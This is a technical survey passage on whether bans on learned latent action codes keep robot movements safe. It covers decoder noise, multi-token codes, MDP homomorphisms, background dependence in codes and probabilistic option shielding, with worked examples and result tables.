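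Predictions also contain errors. If the mask can predict displacement only to within 0.6 cm, it must require a predicted remaining distance of at least 1.6 cm to rule out false permits. Even if every prediction is right, this bans 3 more safe pairs: the quarter code at 2 cm, and the 3-cm and three-quarter codes at 4 cm. Underestimating the remaining distance could also ban the three-quarter code at 8 cm, which leaves 2 cm. The margin is most restrictive near the wall, where the robot already had few codes.

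At 1 cm, even the exact mask bans all three codes, although standing still is safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that the action space usually includes "taking no action", most often as a command of zeros. A learned codebook may not include such a command, and none of the three codes here decodes to zero. Faithfulness concerns only the codes that exist, not safe commands that no code can produce. Theile, Bernardini and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions*, set the stricter goal of a decoder that can produce every feasible command in each state and no infeasible ones.

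The missing hold command also causes trouble earlier. At 4 cm, the 3-cm and three-quarter codes both end exactly 1 cm from the wall. Each move is safe, but no safe code is available afterward. In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call such a choice a safe dead end because it passes the local check but leaves the current policy with no chance of completing the task safely. They add that a different controller might still succeed from the same position. Here, a controller that could send ordinary commands would hold the gripper still or pull it back.

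Checking further ahead does not help when every code moves the gripper toward the wall. From 16 cm, the gripper can use the quarter code nine times, but a tenth use would bring it too close. Every other sequence of codes also brings it too close eventually. A shield that requires a safe continuation forever would therefore ban all three codes at all distances. Adding a code for holding still would solve this, because the gripper could then stop at any allowed distance.

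Finding dead ends in practice is much harder than in this example, because what happens next depends on both the policy and the world. Nguyen and colleagues built a method that rescores a few candidate actions when an alarm indicates that the policy's choice should be rechecked. Across six settings of a benchmark called Safety-CHORES, it lowered the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. If the alarm doesn't go off at a dead end, the method does not rescore any alternatives.

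### Decoders with a random element

The definition of $Z_{\text{safe}}(s)$ assumes that a code has one command in each state. Many decoders instead start from random noise, as ViPRA's does, so that the same input can lead to different commands. Write the decoder as $d(s,z,\xi)$, where $\xi$ is the noise. A designer can then demand safety in the worst case,

$$d(s,z,\xi) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \quad \text{for every possible } \xi,$$

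or accept a small probability $\delta$ of an unsafe command,

$$\Pr_{\xi}\big[\,d(s,z,\xi) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Suppose the displacements in the wall example have normally distributed noise around their stated values, with a standard deviation of 0.2 cm. At 2 cm, the quarter code leaves 1.5 cm on average, 0.5 cm more than the rule requires, and breaks the rule about 0.6% of the time. A limit of 1% therefore allows the code, while a limit of 0.1% bans it. The 3-cm code at 4 cm, which was barely safe without noise, now breaks the rule half the time. The worst-case rule bans every code at every distance, because normally distributed noise can be arbitrarily large. It becomes usable only if the designer limits the noise or the size of the command.

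Even a small probability of error adds up over many decisions. With $\delta$ = 0.1%, a robot that makes 1,000 independent decisions right at the limit has a 63% chance of at least one unsafe command. Verifying such a low probability also takes many samples. To conclude with 95% confidence that a single code in a single state is unsafe less than 0.1% of the time, the system needs about 3,000 decoded samples without a violation. Krasowski and colleagues consider probabilistic methods most suitable where designers cannot put firm bounds on measurement errors, model errors and disturbances. These methods will occasionally let an unsafe action through.

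Another solution is to remove the randomness. *Latent Barrier Steering* (Zhang, Li and da Silva, 2026) fixes its planner's noise so that each code decodes to a single path. The verdict on a code then applies only to that noise, so the robot has to use the same noise when it moves.

Uncertainty about the state has a similar effect. A robot with cameras can only estimate its distance from the wall, so it cannot determine exactly which $Z_{\text{safe}}(s)$ applies. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) addresses this problem for latent states. It defines safety in terms of the physical state and the control input, then uses a decoder to predict a distribution over physical states and evaluates the safety requirement on that distribution. For codes, the probability of meeting the safety requirement would have to account for both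 decoder noise and uncertainty about the state.

### Codes that last for many control steps

One code can stand for a sequence of commands. Every position the arm passes through then has to be safe, not just the endpoint, because the arm might enter a person's space on the way.

Zhang and colleagues make this precise for a planner in which a short vector of at most four numbers selects an entire path. They measure safety with a barrier function $b$, which is zero or positive at safe positions and negative at unsafe ones. The margin of a code is the lowest value along its path, minus a buffer $\delta$:

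$$m(z) = \min_{k}\big(b(\tau^k(z)) - \delta\big),$$

where $\tau^k(z)$ is the $k$-th point of the path. Codes with $m(z) \ge 0$ form the safe set, which is $Z_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for one fixed situation. The planner actually uses a smooth approximation of the minimum, so that it can follow the slope toward safer codes. The approximation never exceeds the true minimum, so it can cause false bans but no false permits at the points it checks. The spaces between those points require a separate argument.

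Their analysis also suggests how a ban could work in a continuous code space, where nobody can list every forbidden code. If moving a distance $r$ in code space changes the margin by at most $L r$, then the safety judgment for a code with margin $m$ also holds for all codes within a distance of $m/L$. The planner's training encourages this smoothness by placing similar paths close together, but Zhang and colleagues state that the training does not guarantee it.

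The planner was tested on navigation in a plane, movement of a Franka robot's gripper and navigation in a maze. Forbidden regions that the planner had never encountered were added after training. Some versions moved the code toward safety, some corrected the path point by point, and the full method did both. The table gives results for the last of three sets of forbidden regions. The first figure in each cell is the share of episodes with a safe path, and the second is the share that reached the goal.

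| Method | Plane | Gripper | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the code only | 10% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 20% / 95% |
| Correct the path only | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 53% |
| Pick the safest of 64 random codes, then correct the path | 100% / 0% | 100% / 36% | 98% / 0% |
| Change the code, then correct the path | 100% / 82% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 93% |

Changing the code left 80% to 90% of episodes unsafe. The search improved the median margin from −1.03 to −0.08 in the plane, but in each domain it stopped before reaching the safe set in at least 84% of episodes. The planner had an exact formula for the forbidden regions and a code space designed for such searches, so codes learned from video are unlikely to make the task easier. Correcting the path made the plans safe, but it worked well only when the code had already selected a suitable route. The guarantee covers only the gripper's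 planned path, not the rest of the arm or any deviation from the plan.

The search took between 0.35 and 4.5 seconds before each movement, and the scene may change during the search or while the code is running. Nguyen and colleagues note that a robot can end up in different states even when it carries out the same block of commands after the same observations, whereas when a language model adds a word, the text it will continue from is known exactly.

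Suppose the wall in the example is the side of a cart that may roll toward the gripper at up to 1 cm per second. A code that runs for one second has to leave at least 2 cm between the gripper and the cart, which rules out 3 of the 10 safe pairs. A code that runs for four seconds has to leave 5 cm, which rules out 6. At close range, even holding still for four seconds is unsafe. A check that runs ten times per second has to allow for only 0.1 cm of cart movement between checks, provided the robot can still back away fast enough. A mask on long codes therefore needs either wider margins than a check on single commands or a way to interrupt a code.

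### Codes made of several tokens

Many latent action models, including ViPRA, build each code from several tokens. If each code has 4 tokens drawn from a codebook of 8, banning one token wherever it occurs removes 1,695 of the 4,096 possible sequences (41%) and leaves $7^4 = 2{,}401$. Banning the token in only one position removes 512 sequences, and banning one complete sequence removes only that sequence.

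The effect depends strongly on the design of the code. In LAPA, the settings of a network layer just before the codebook determine the length of the sequence, so the length reflects an engineering choice rather than the number of distinct movements. *LARY* (2026), a benchmark for latent actions, trained comparison models that use sequences of 16 tokens from a codebook of 8 entries. *ELA* (2026), a method for learning policies from video demonstrations, also uses 16 tokens, but each has 6,561 possible values because it is made of four numbers, each rounded to one of nine levels.

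| Tokens per code | Codebook size | Possible sequences | Share removed by banning one token everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 23% |
| 4 | 8 | 4,096 | 41% |
| 16 | 8 | about 280 trillion | 88% |
| 16 | 6,561 | about $10^{61}$ | 0.24% |

These figures count possible sequences, and a policy may use only a small fraction of them. Even so, they indicate that choosing the right unit for a ban is hard. With a small codebook, banning one token affects a large share of what the robot can do. With a large one, banning a single token has little effect, and nobody can test all the sequences. Larger designs can perform better, however. On two simulated tasks, the success rate of *ELA* rose from 0.59 with 4 tokens to 0.83 with 16, then fell to 0.78 with 32. Reducing the codebook from 6,561 to 625 values lowered the success rate from 0.83 to 0.47.

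A ban on single tokens also cannot express a rule about combinations. Suppose a code has two tokens, one for the direction of a movement and one for its size, and there is a wall on the right. Large movements to the right are unsafe, and all other combinations are safe. Banning "right" also forbids small movements to the right, and banning "large" also forbids large movements to the left. To forbid only the unsafe combination, the mask must block "large" only after the policy has chosen "right".

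Such a mask can represent any set of safe sequences if the policy produces its tokens in order. At each position, it forbids a token only if adding it would leave no safe way to complete the sequence. The system must therefore know which partial sequences can still be completed safely. With 4 tokens, each chosen from 8 options, it could decode and check all 4,096 sequences, though perhaps not at every control step. With 16 tokens, it would have to rely on a sample of sequences or a learned prediction. Learned tokens may also not separate the properties of a motion as neatly as direction and size do, as the codebook use in ViPRA showed.

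### MDP homomorphisms

The question of when one action can stand for different actions in different states is older than learned codes. It has a precise answer for Markov decision processes, or MDPs, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, describe when a small MDP is a valid simplification of a large one. A function $f$ maps each state to a simpler state, and a separate function $g_s$ for each state $s$ recodes the actions available there. The pair is an MDP homomorphism if

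$$P'(f(s), g_s(a), f(s')) = \sum_{s'' \in [s']_f} P(s,a,s''), \qquad R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a).$$

Here $P$ and $R$ are the transition probabilities and rewards of the large MDP, $P'$ and $R'$ are those of the small one, and $[s']_f$ contains all states that $f$ maps to the same simple state as $s'$. In words, an action and its recoded version must earn the same reward and lead to the same simple states with the same probabilities.

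Their example is a square grid with the goal in one corner. Cells A and B are mirror images across the grid's diagonal of symmetry, so moving east from A is equivalent to moving north from B. Both moves lead one step closer to the goal. The small MDP merges A and B into one cell and calls both moves "east". To apply a policy for the small grid to the large one, the system translates "east" back into north whenever the agent is in B. If several real actions correspond to one recoded action, the translated policy divides the probability equally among them. The translation therefore acts as a decoder, and as a random one when it divides probability this way. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this construction into a state abstraction and an interface adapter that translates actions.

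Banning the recoded action "east" in the merged cell therefore bans two different moves in the large grid. This is faithful if the two moves are both safe or both unsafe, which the homomorphism ensures only if the safety rule depends on nothing that the small MDP leaves out. Even then, whether "east" is safe can depend on the simple state, so a fixed ban on "east" also requires the answer to be the same in every simple state.

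The wall example shows that a simplification can be exact for the task but wrong for safety. If the 3-cm code is left out and the reward is the fraction of the remaining distance that the gripper covers, the quarter code always earns 0.25 and the three-quarter code always earns 0.75. If $f$ also merges all distances into one state and $g_s$ divides each displacement by the current distance, both of Ravindran and Barto's conditions hold exactly. (They assume a finite number of states, but the conditions make sense here too.) But the quarter code is safe at 2 cm and unsafe at 1 cm, and the merged state doesn't record the distance. The simplification is correct for this reward because the reward ignores the wall. To protect the safety rule, the designer would have to include violations in the reward or merge only pairs that have the same safety verdict.

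Exact homomorphisms are rare, so Ravindran and Barto also define approximate ones, which average the behavior of the merged pairs. This average can hide differences that matter for safety. One of their examples is a navigation task in an area with four similar quadrants that have obstacles in slightly different places. In the simplified map, a move into one particular region succeeds with probability one half. In the real area, the move always works in some quadrants and is always blocked in others. A mask based on the simplified map would either allow the move in all four quadrants or forbid it in all four.

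Their main theorem limits how much total reward the approximation can lose:

$$\lVert V^* - V^{\pi} \rVert \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_{r'}\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right).$$

The left side is the largest gap, over all states, between the best possible value and the value of the translated policy. $K_r$ and $K_p$ are the largest errors in the rewards and in the transition probabilities, $\delta_{r'}$ is the range of rewards in the small MDP, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ = 0.99, $K_r$ = 0.01 and $K_p$ = 0.02, the limit is 200, although no policy can lose more than 100. The limit also concerns total reward, so a policy can stay well within it and still hit a wall in one state.

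Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, extend the exact definition to actions that last several time steps. The transition probabilities must then match for each possible duration. A code that takes 5 steps in one state and 50 in another would fail this test unless the simplified model keeps the two states separate. That distinction is useful for a robot near moving people, since a longer movement gives someone more time to step in the way. Ravindran and Barto describe the exact conditions as very strict and often find a useful simplification only for part of a problem. In one example with five similar rooms, the whole task has no useful simplification, but a single small model covers the subtask of collecting an object and leaving a room. A rule on codes may likewise be easier to justify for one skill in one kind of setting than for everything a robot does.

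### The transition-equivalence condition

A more recent condition comes from work on language-model agents, which act by writing text for tools such as search engines. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, replace recurring pieces of such text with single learned symbols to save computation. Each symbol is a latent action, $z$, that stands for a set of text segments, its realizations. They call it executable if replacing one realization, $a$, with another, $a'$, never changes the result, whatever came before:

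$$\mathcal{T}(h, a) \approx \mathcal{T}(h, a') \quad \text{for all } h.$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $\mathcal{T}(h, a)$ is the transition that results when the agent adds $a$ to $h$, and $\approx$ means equal in every outcome that matters for the task.

In the wall example, this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. The 3-cm code meets the condition because it has only one realization, but no fixed ban handles it correctly. A code that covers a quarter of the distance to the 1-cm line has realizations from 0 cm to 3.75 cm. Starting from 2 cm, these have very different effects, so the code fails the condition even though it is safe at every distance. The mismatch arises because the condition requires realizations to be interchangeable after the same history, while a fixed ban is correct only if the verdict stays the same across different histories.

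The condition fits state-dependent masks better if it compares only the commands that the decoder might produce for a given code in the current state. When the condition holds, these commands have equivalent effects, so the mask can allow or ban them together, even if the decoder is random. This still assumes that the outcomes that matter for the task include harm, just as using an MDP homomorphism assumes that the reward accounts for harm.

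Nobody can test all histories, so Huang and colleagues use a substitute. They measure how predictable the next piece of text is after a segment $x$:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{w} p(w \mid x)\,\log_2 p(w \mid x),$$

where $p(w \mid x)$ is the share of cases in which $w$ follows $x$. They turn a segment into a latent action only if it occurs often and $H(x)$ is low. Standard phrases for calling a tool pass this filter, while a specific search query does not. If the threshold is too generous, the filter may also replace the query itself. The search tool then receives no usable request, and performance collapses abruptly instead of declining little by little.

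Predictability would be a poor guide to safety for a robot. Suppose a code produces the same movement in 99% of cases and a collision in the other 1%. The entropy of the outcome is then only 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss, so a filter based on entropy could easily accept the code. The collisions might all occur in one identifiable situation, such as when the gripper is already close to a wall, but an average over all situations would not show this.

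## How much does the effect of a code change with the situation?

In the wall example, each decoder was a short formula, so anyone could work out when a code was safe. With codes learned from video, researchers have to measure how much the link between a code and a movement depends on the scene. The link can fail when a model assigns a code to a movement or when the decoder turns the code back into a movement.

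### Encoder variation and decoder variation

The inverse model, or encoder, infers codes from video. Encoder variation means the same physical action gets different codes in different scenes. Decoder variation means the same code leads to different commands in different states.

Any list of dangerous codes that a designer compiles from examples is unreliable if the encoder gives the same motion different codes in different settings. Suppose a designer collects 100 clips of a robot arm swinging too fast in a kitchen, finds that the encoder assigns entry 5 to all of them, and bans entry 5. In a workshop with a moving conveyor belt, the encoder assigns entry 5 to only 70 of 100 identical swings and entry 2 to the rest. A policy that learned from the workshop clips can then produce the fast swing with entry 2, which the designer has not banned.

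A fixed ban on a code fails when the decoder turns that code into different movements in different situations, even if the encoder is perfectly consistent. This happened with the quarter code in the wall example, where the limit was 2 cm per movement.

Because the encoder does not run on the robot, a designer could compile the list from the decoder's outputs alone. The encoder can still make those outputs vary with the situation, though, because the decoder usually learns from pairs of commands and codes that the encoder produced. If entry 2 accompanied fast swings in the workshop and slow ones in the kitchen, a decoder that also receives the camera image can reduce its training error by giving entry 2 a different command in each room.

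### How much the background changes a code

In *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured encoder variation on four simulated tasks, in which a hopper, a cheetah, a walker or a humanoid moves in front of unrelated natural videos. The simulator marks which pixels belong to the body, so the researchers could edit the background without changing the body.

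One test compares the influence of two kinds of motion. The researchers froze the background by copying its pixels from the first frame into the second, and recorded how far the code moved, $d_{\text{bg}}$. They then froze the body instead and recorded $d_{\text{agent}}$. The background's share of the response is

$$\frac{d_{\text{bg}}}{d_{\text{bg}} + d_{\text{agent}}}.$$

A code that represented only the body's movement would have a share close to zero.

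In the other test, the researchers replaced the static parts of the background in both frames with those from another clip. They divided the mean squared change in the code by the mean squared distance between the codes of two random transitions. A value of 1 would mean that new scenery changes the code as much as switching to an unrelated transition.

The table gives averages over the four tasks, with 3,200 transitions per task. The last column, which covers only the hopper, gives the error of a linear probe that predicts the true actions from the codes.

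| Method | Background's share of the response to motion | Change after a static swap | Action error, hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO, which predicts pixels | 76% | 0.69 | 16.55 |
| LAOM, which predicts learned image features | 40% | 0.28 | 2.70 |
| LAOM with 128,000 action labels | 25% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| The method of *Segment to Focus*, which predicts only the body's pixels | 19% | 0.21 | 2.41 |
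| Agent-State LAM, the method of Xie and colleagues | 9% | 0.14 | 1.14 |

The 128,000 labels, which cover 2.6% of the training transitions, reduced but did not remove LAOM's dependence on the background. On the hopper, LAOM with labels predicted the true actions better than Agent-State LAM did, although its codes responded more to the background across the four tasks. A linear probe can ignore the parts of a code that vary with the background, but those parts still affect which codebook entry is nearest, and so whether a ban applies. Action error, a common measure of code quality, is therefore a poor guide to whether a list of banned codes will still work in a new scene.

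Agent-State LAM compresses each image into a summary of 384 numbers, compared with 12,288 in LAOM's image features, and infers codes from pairs of summaries. Compression alone did not help, and on the hopper it gave an error of 3.32, worse than plain LAOM. The improvement came from a second training task, in which the model has to pick out the frame a summary came from among neighboring frames in the same video. The body's pose changes from frame to frame, so it is more useful for this task than the scenery, which looks much the same.

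The codes of LAOM and Agent-State LAM in these tests are long continuous vectors, so the tests do not measure how often new scenery would move a code from one codebook entry to another. Xie and colleagues tested discrete codes on real robot video, using a version of UniVLA whose codes have four tokens with 16 options each. On Bridge V2, a large collection of robot manipulation clips, they used a linear probe to predict the gripper's displacement from the codes. An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average. The error was 0.75 for UniVLA fine-tuned on the same clips and 0.50 with their method added. With the continuous vectors that are rounded to make the discrete codes, the errors were 0.59 and 0.33, so the rounding lost information in both cases. These errors include every loss of information, not only background dependence, but they suggest that even an improved discrete code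 specifies the robot's movement only loosely.

### Why background changes enter the codes

Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain the effect with a simplified model in which every function is linear. They divide the state into a part that the robot's actions control and an exogenous part, such as the background, that changes on its own. The next observation is then

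$$o' = o + q + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the change due to the action and $\varepsilon$ is the change due to the exogenous part. The encoder and the forward model are

$$z = Co + Do', \qquad \hat{o}' = Ao + Bz,$$

and training chooses the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ to minimize the average squared difference between $o'$ and $\hat{o}'$.

Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, the position of an arm and the brightness of the background. The change in position has a variance of 1, the change in brightness has a variance of 4, and the code can hold only one number. If the code holds the change in position, the forward model can't predict the change in brightness, and its average squared error is 4, compared with 1 if the code holds the change in brightness. Training therefore produces a code that represents brightness rather than the arm's movement.

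Lee and colleagues prove a more general result. If $\varepsilon$ varies in every direction of the observation space, no optimal solution has a code that is independent of the next exogenous state. For contradiction, they assume that such a solution exists. The term $Bz$ can correct the prediction only in directions within the range of $B$. Exogenous changes also occur in those directions, and a code that is independent of them leaves an error there. Replacing the encoder with $C = -B^{+}A$ and $D = B^{+}$, where $B^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $B$, gives a code that carries everything needed to remove this error, including the exogenous part. This lowers the loss, so the original solution was not optimal.

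The condition on $\varepsilon$ is strong. If the arm's variance in the example were 4 and the background's were 1, the best code would hold only the arm's movement. The theorem does not cover this case because the background affects only one of the two numbers. Lee and colleagues consider the condition natural for large collections of uncurated video, which contain many kinds of exogenous change. They also acknowledge the gap between linear models and the networks researchers use.

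They therefore tested the prediction on LAPA, using pairs of clips that show the same action by robots that look different. They inferred a code from an earlier frame of the first robot and a later frame of the second, then gave the forward model this code and the same earlier frame. If the code held only the action, the prediction would show the first robot after the movement. Instead, it looked like the second robot, so the code had carried the robot's appearance as well as its movement. The prediction's similarity to the correct frame was 7.3 decibels lower than with an ordinary code, or roughly five times the squared pixel error.

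Two kinds of additional training objective reduce the problem. One uses pairs of clips that show the same action in different exogenous conditions, such as two camera views. The model infers the code from one clip and uses it to predict the later frame of the other, so only information the clips share helps the prediction. In the linear model, with suitably normalized data, this amounts to canonical correlation analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which two sets of measurements vary together.

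The other objective trains the code to predict a target that hardly depends on the background, such as the true action or optical flow. Let $z$ and $\tilde z$ be the codes for the same action in two exogenous conditions, $W$ the linear map that predicts the target from a code, $L$ the average squared error of this prediction, and $\eta$ a limit on how much the target itself differs between the conditions. Then

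$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W(z - \tilde z)\rVert^2 \le 6L + 3\eta.$$

With action labels, $\eta$ is zero, so accurate predictions force $Wz$ and $W\tilde z$ to be close. But the bound limits only the differences between the codes that change $W$'s output. It can cover the whole code only if the target contains at least as many numbers as the code. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, LAOM's codes have 8,192 numbers, and the action has far fewer. This may partly explain why the background still affected the codes after training with 128,000 labels.

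Lee and colleagues also trained LAPA's latent action model from scratch on Bridge V2 and repeated the swap test. Without a remedy, the prediction was 0.7 decibels closer to the wrong robot than to the right one. With action labels, paired clips or pretrained image features, it was 3.2 to 4.0 decibels closer to the right robot. The normalized error in predicting the gripper's displacement fell from 0.42 to 0.12 with labels, to 0.36 with paired clips and to 0.32 with pretrained features.

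This comparison excludes wrist rotation and gripper opening because no model predicted either better than a constant guess would. Xie and colleagues likewise report that both are hard to recover from video. A designer would therefore have little information for identifying the codes that tip a cup or release an object, even if those codes were consistent across backgrounds.

### Moving a code to another scene

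Transfer tests keep the code fixed and change the scene, which is closer to testing how much a decoder's commands vary with the scene. However, most of them examine the forward model's predicted images instead of a decoder's commands.

*ConLA* (Dai, Lan and colleagues, 2026) extracted codes for movement up, down, left and right from video clips and applied them to other images. On human video, predictions made with LAPA's codes mostly reproduced visual content from the source clip, while those made with *ConLA*'s codes showed the intended movement. The paper compares them using example images without a score, so the comparison shows that codes can transfer between scenes but not how reliably they do.

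*ConLA* gets this consistency from category labels such as "picking" and "placing". Training pulls together the codes of clips in the same category and pushes apart those of different categories. A gentle placement and a violent one belong to the same category, so training may bring their codes closer together, which could make it harder to ban only the violent one.

When both learned from human video, *ConLA* also had a higher success rate than LAPA on four simulated robot tasks, 64.6% compared with 52.1%. This is evidence that the codes help with pretraining, but it doesn't test them on a running robot, because before fine-tuning on robot commands, Dai and colleagues discard the part of the network that outputs codes.

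Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, used a different approach that needs no labels. They train a world model to predict the next frames, once from the current frame and the code, and once from the code alone. They reward the encoder when the first prediction succeeds and penalize it when the second does, because a code that is enough to predict the next frames by itself must contain information about the scene. When they applied a sequence of codes from one clip to the opening frame of another, the gripper soon moved much as it had in the source clip, but the objects moved differently because they started in different places. So even a code with a consistent effect on the gripper can push a cup in one scene and miss it in another.

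*CLAW* also introduces a leakage score. For transitions that share the same true action, the score compares the prediction error when a code is used in its own scene with the error when it is moved to the other scenes. A code that works equally well in every scene scores 0, and one that stores the next frame scores 1. In the video game Ninja, *CLAW* scored 0.17, compared with 0.35 for LAPO and 0.86 for CoMo, another latent action model. In Climber, a second game, the scores were 0.51, 0.68 and 0.80, so *CLAW*'s codes still depended considerably on the scene.

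A low score can also be misleading, because a code that has no effect in any scene will score low too. AdaWorld, a model with continuous codes, scored 0.01 in the survival game Crafter, but replacing its codes with random ones hardly changed its predictions. Ayalew and colleagues therefore report the score together with a measure of how strongly the predictions depend on the code.

In their Crafter data, when an obstacle blocks the player, the recorded command is a movement, but the image hardly changes. An encoder that has only the images may give this transition a code similar to the one for doing nothing. A robot arm pressing against a wall or a person also barely moves, so a list of dangerous codes compiled from video could miss this kind of harm.

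In one experiment, Xie and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to convert codes into robot commands without using the state, then fed the commands to a separate world model. On RT-1, another robot dataset, the arm's path in the generated video scored 53.3 for accuracy with codes from Agent-State LAM and 48.2 with codes from fine-tuned UniVLA, compared with 86.9 for the true commands. Because this decoder gives each code the same command in every state, the gap must come from the codes or from the limits of a linear map, not from the decoder varying with the state.

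### When the decoder is supposed to vary

Some designers want the meaning of a code to change with the state. Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, built a system for people who control a robot arm with seven joints through a joystick with two axes. The joystick supplies the code $z$, and a decoder learned from demonstrations computes the command

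$$a_h = \phi(z, c),$$

where the context $c$ contains the robot's state and, in some versions, its estimate of what the person wants to do. Earlier systems used principal component analysis, which gives each joystick direction a fixed combination of joint movements wherever the arm is. With the learned decoder, one axis can move the arm through reaching for a piece of tofu and stabbing it, and the other through cutting and scooping. If stabbing is dangerous because a hand is near the plate, a fixed ban on that joystick direction would also prevent reaching.

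Losey and colleagues limit this variation by requiring consistency, meaning that the same latent action should have similar effects in nearby states. This makes the robot predictable for the person holding the joystick, but the same action can still be safe in one state and unsafe in a nearby one. In the earlier example, the quarter code is safe at 1.4 cm from the wall, where it leaves 1.05 cm, but unsafe at 1.2 cm, where it leaves 0.9 cm. The two movements differ by only half a millimeter. Consistency also allows the effect to change gradually, so the same code may do quite different things in states that are far apart.

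In this system, the decoded command is not always the final one. The robot mixes it with an autonomous action $a_r$ that helps the person reach the likely goal:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_h + \alpha\,a_r.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the command comes from the assistance, which changes as the robot revises its estimate of the goal. A mask on joystick inputs would have to predict the combined command $a$, since a safe input $a_h$ can still produce an unsafe $a$.

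None of these experiments compared codes with a safety rule, so none provides a rate of false permits. That rate cannot be inferred from the average variation in codes. Suppose a new background changes 40% of a robot's codes, but only by replacing the code for one slow movement with the code for another. A ban on the codes for fast movements would still be correct. If a second robot's codes change in only 1% of cases, but each change gives a fast movement the code of a slow one, every change creates a false permit. Researchers could count false permits in a simulator by checking the decoded commands against the rule.

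Codes that ignore the background also pose a problem for rules about people. Lee and colleagues assume that the exogenous part of the state changes independently of the robot's actions. This is reasonable for someone walking past in the distance, but not for someone the arm is about to hit. The more completely an encoder removes such people from the codes, the more a safety rule needs another source for their positions.

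## What happened when researchers restricted the codes or skills?

Only a few experiments have restricted a robot's skills or codes and then counted unsafe movements. In these experiments, the skills were either defined by hand or learned from recordings that included the motor commands, so the researchers could check which commands a code stood for. This is much harder with codes learned from video.

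### Estimating whether a skill will finish safely

Small risks at single steps add up over a long skill. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) developed a method that estimates, before a skill starts, the chance that all its steps will be safe. They use the standard options framework, in which an option is a skill with a set of states where it can start, a policy that picks its individual actions, and a rule for when it stops. A code that decodes to a series of commands fits this description.

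The method begins with written safety rules, which a program turns into $P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)$, the probability that a single action $a$ is safe in state $s$. The safety of an option $o$ is then

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the average covers all the ways the option could unfold from $s$.

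Calculating this average directly would take a model of the environment. Ascari and colleagues instead train a critic, a function that learns the value from experience. After each step, they move the critic's estimate for the current state toward

$$y_t = P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\,\big[\beta + (1-\beta)\,\hat P(\text{safe} \mid s_{t+1},o)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the probability that the option ends on reaching $s_{t+1}$ and $\hat P$ is the critic's own estimate. If the option ends there, only the current step counts. Otherwise, the step's safety is multiplied by the estimated safety of the remaining steps.

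Suppose an option takes three steps along a street and the third step runs into a pedestrian. A check on single actions would approve the first two steps. The critic first learns that the option has a safety of 0 just before the third step. Later updates carry this value back to the second step and then to the first, so the critic eventually rates the option as unsafe from the start. The paper proves that if no option lasts more than $N$ steps, $N$ exact updates of every state give the correct values, whatever the initial estimates were.

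These values depend on the policy inside each option, but not on how the high-level policy chooses among options. Experience gathered under any high-level policy can therefore train the critic. If a decoder served as the policy inside each option, retraining the decoder would make the critic out of date.

The method then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

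$$\Pi^{+}(o \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} P(\text{safe} \mid s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}.$$

Suppose the policy gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the critic rates their safety at 0.1, 0.9 and 1. The new probabilities are 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23, so the robot still picks the most dangerous option about one time in seven. The shield blocks an option only when its estimated safety is exactly zero, which the neural version of the critic never outputs. The new probabilities also depend only on the options' relative safety. If all three had a 1% chance of finishing safely, their probabilities would stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A strict mask would need a minimum safety level and a fallback for states where no option reaches it.

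The formula also treats the safety of successive steps as independent once the option's path is known. Suppose a rule forbids driving in an aisle with a person in it, and a blurred camera image leaves a 10% chance that someone is there. A ten-step trip down the aisle has a 90% chance of being safe, because the person is either there throughout or not at all. But the formula multiplies ten values of 0.9 and gives a 35% chance. Persistent sensor errors would make the method too cautious about long skills.

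### Safer skills on two city maps

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent can move in four directions or stop, and each of its four options takes it to the next intersection in one direction. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger map also has a military zone that is always forbidden. On the smaller map, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so braking at the last moment can fail. The researchers assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

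The researchers compared two versions of the shield with several other methods, giving each ten training runs of 500,000 steps. One version trained the critic beforehand, and the other trained it alongside the policy.

| Compared with | Map | Fewer violations, critic trained beforehand | Fewer violations, critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options with a limit on total cost | Large | close to 100% | 83% |
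| Options with a limit on total cost | Small | 99% | 80% |
| Options with a fixed penalty | Small | 99% | 79% |
| Shield on single moves | Small | 98% | 75% |

Both versions also learned to reach the goal. The shield on single moves is the most relevant comparison for skills because it used the same rules but looked only one step ahead. On the large map, the agent with that shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

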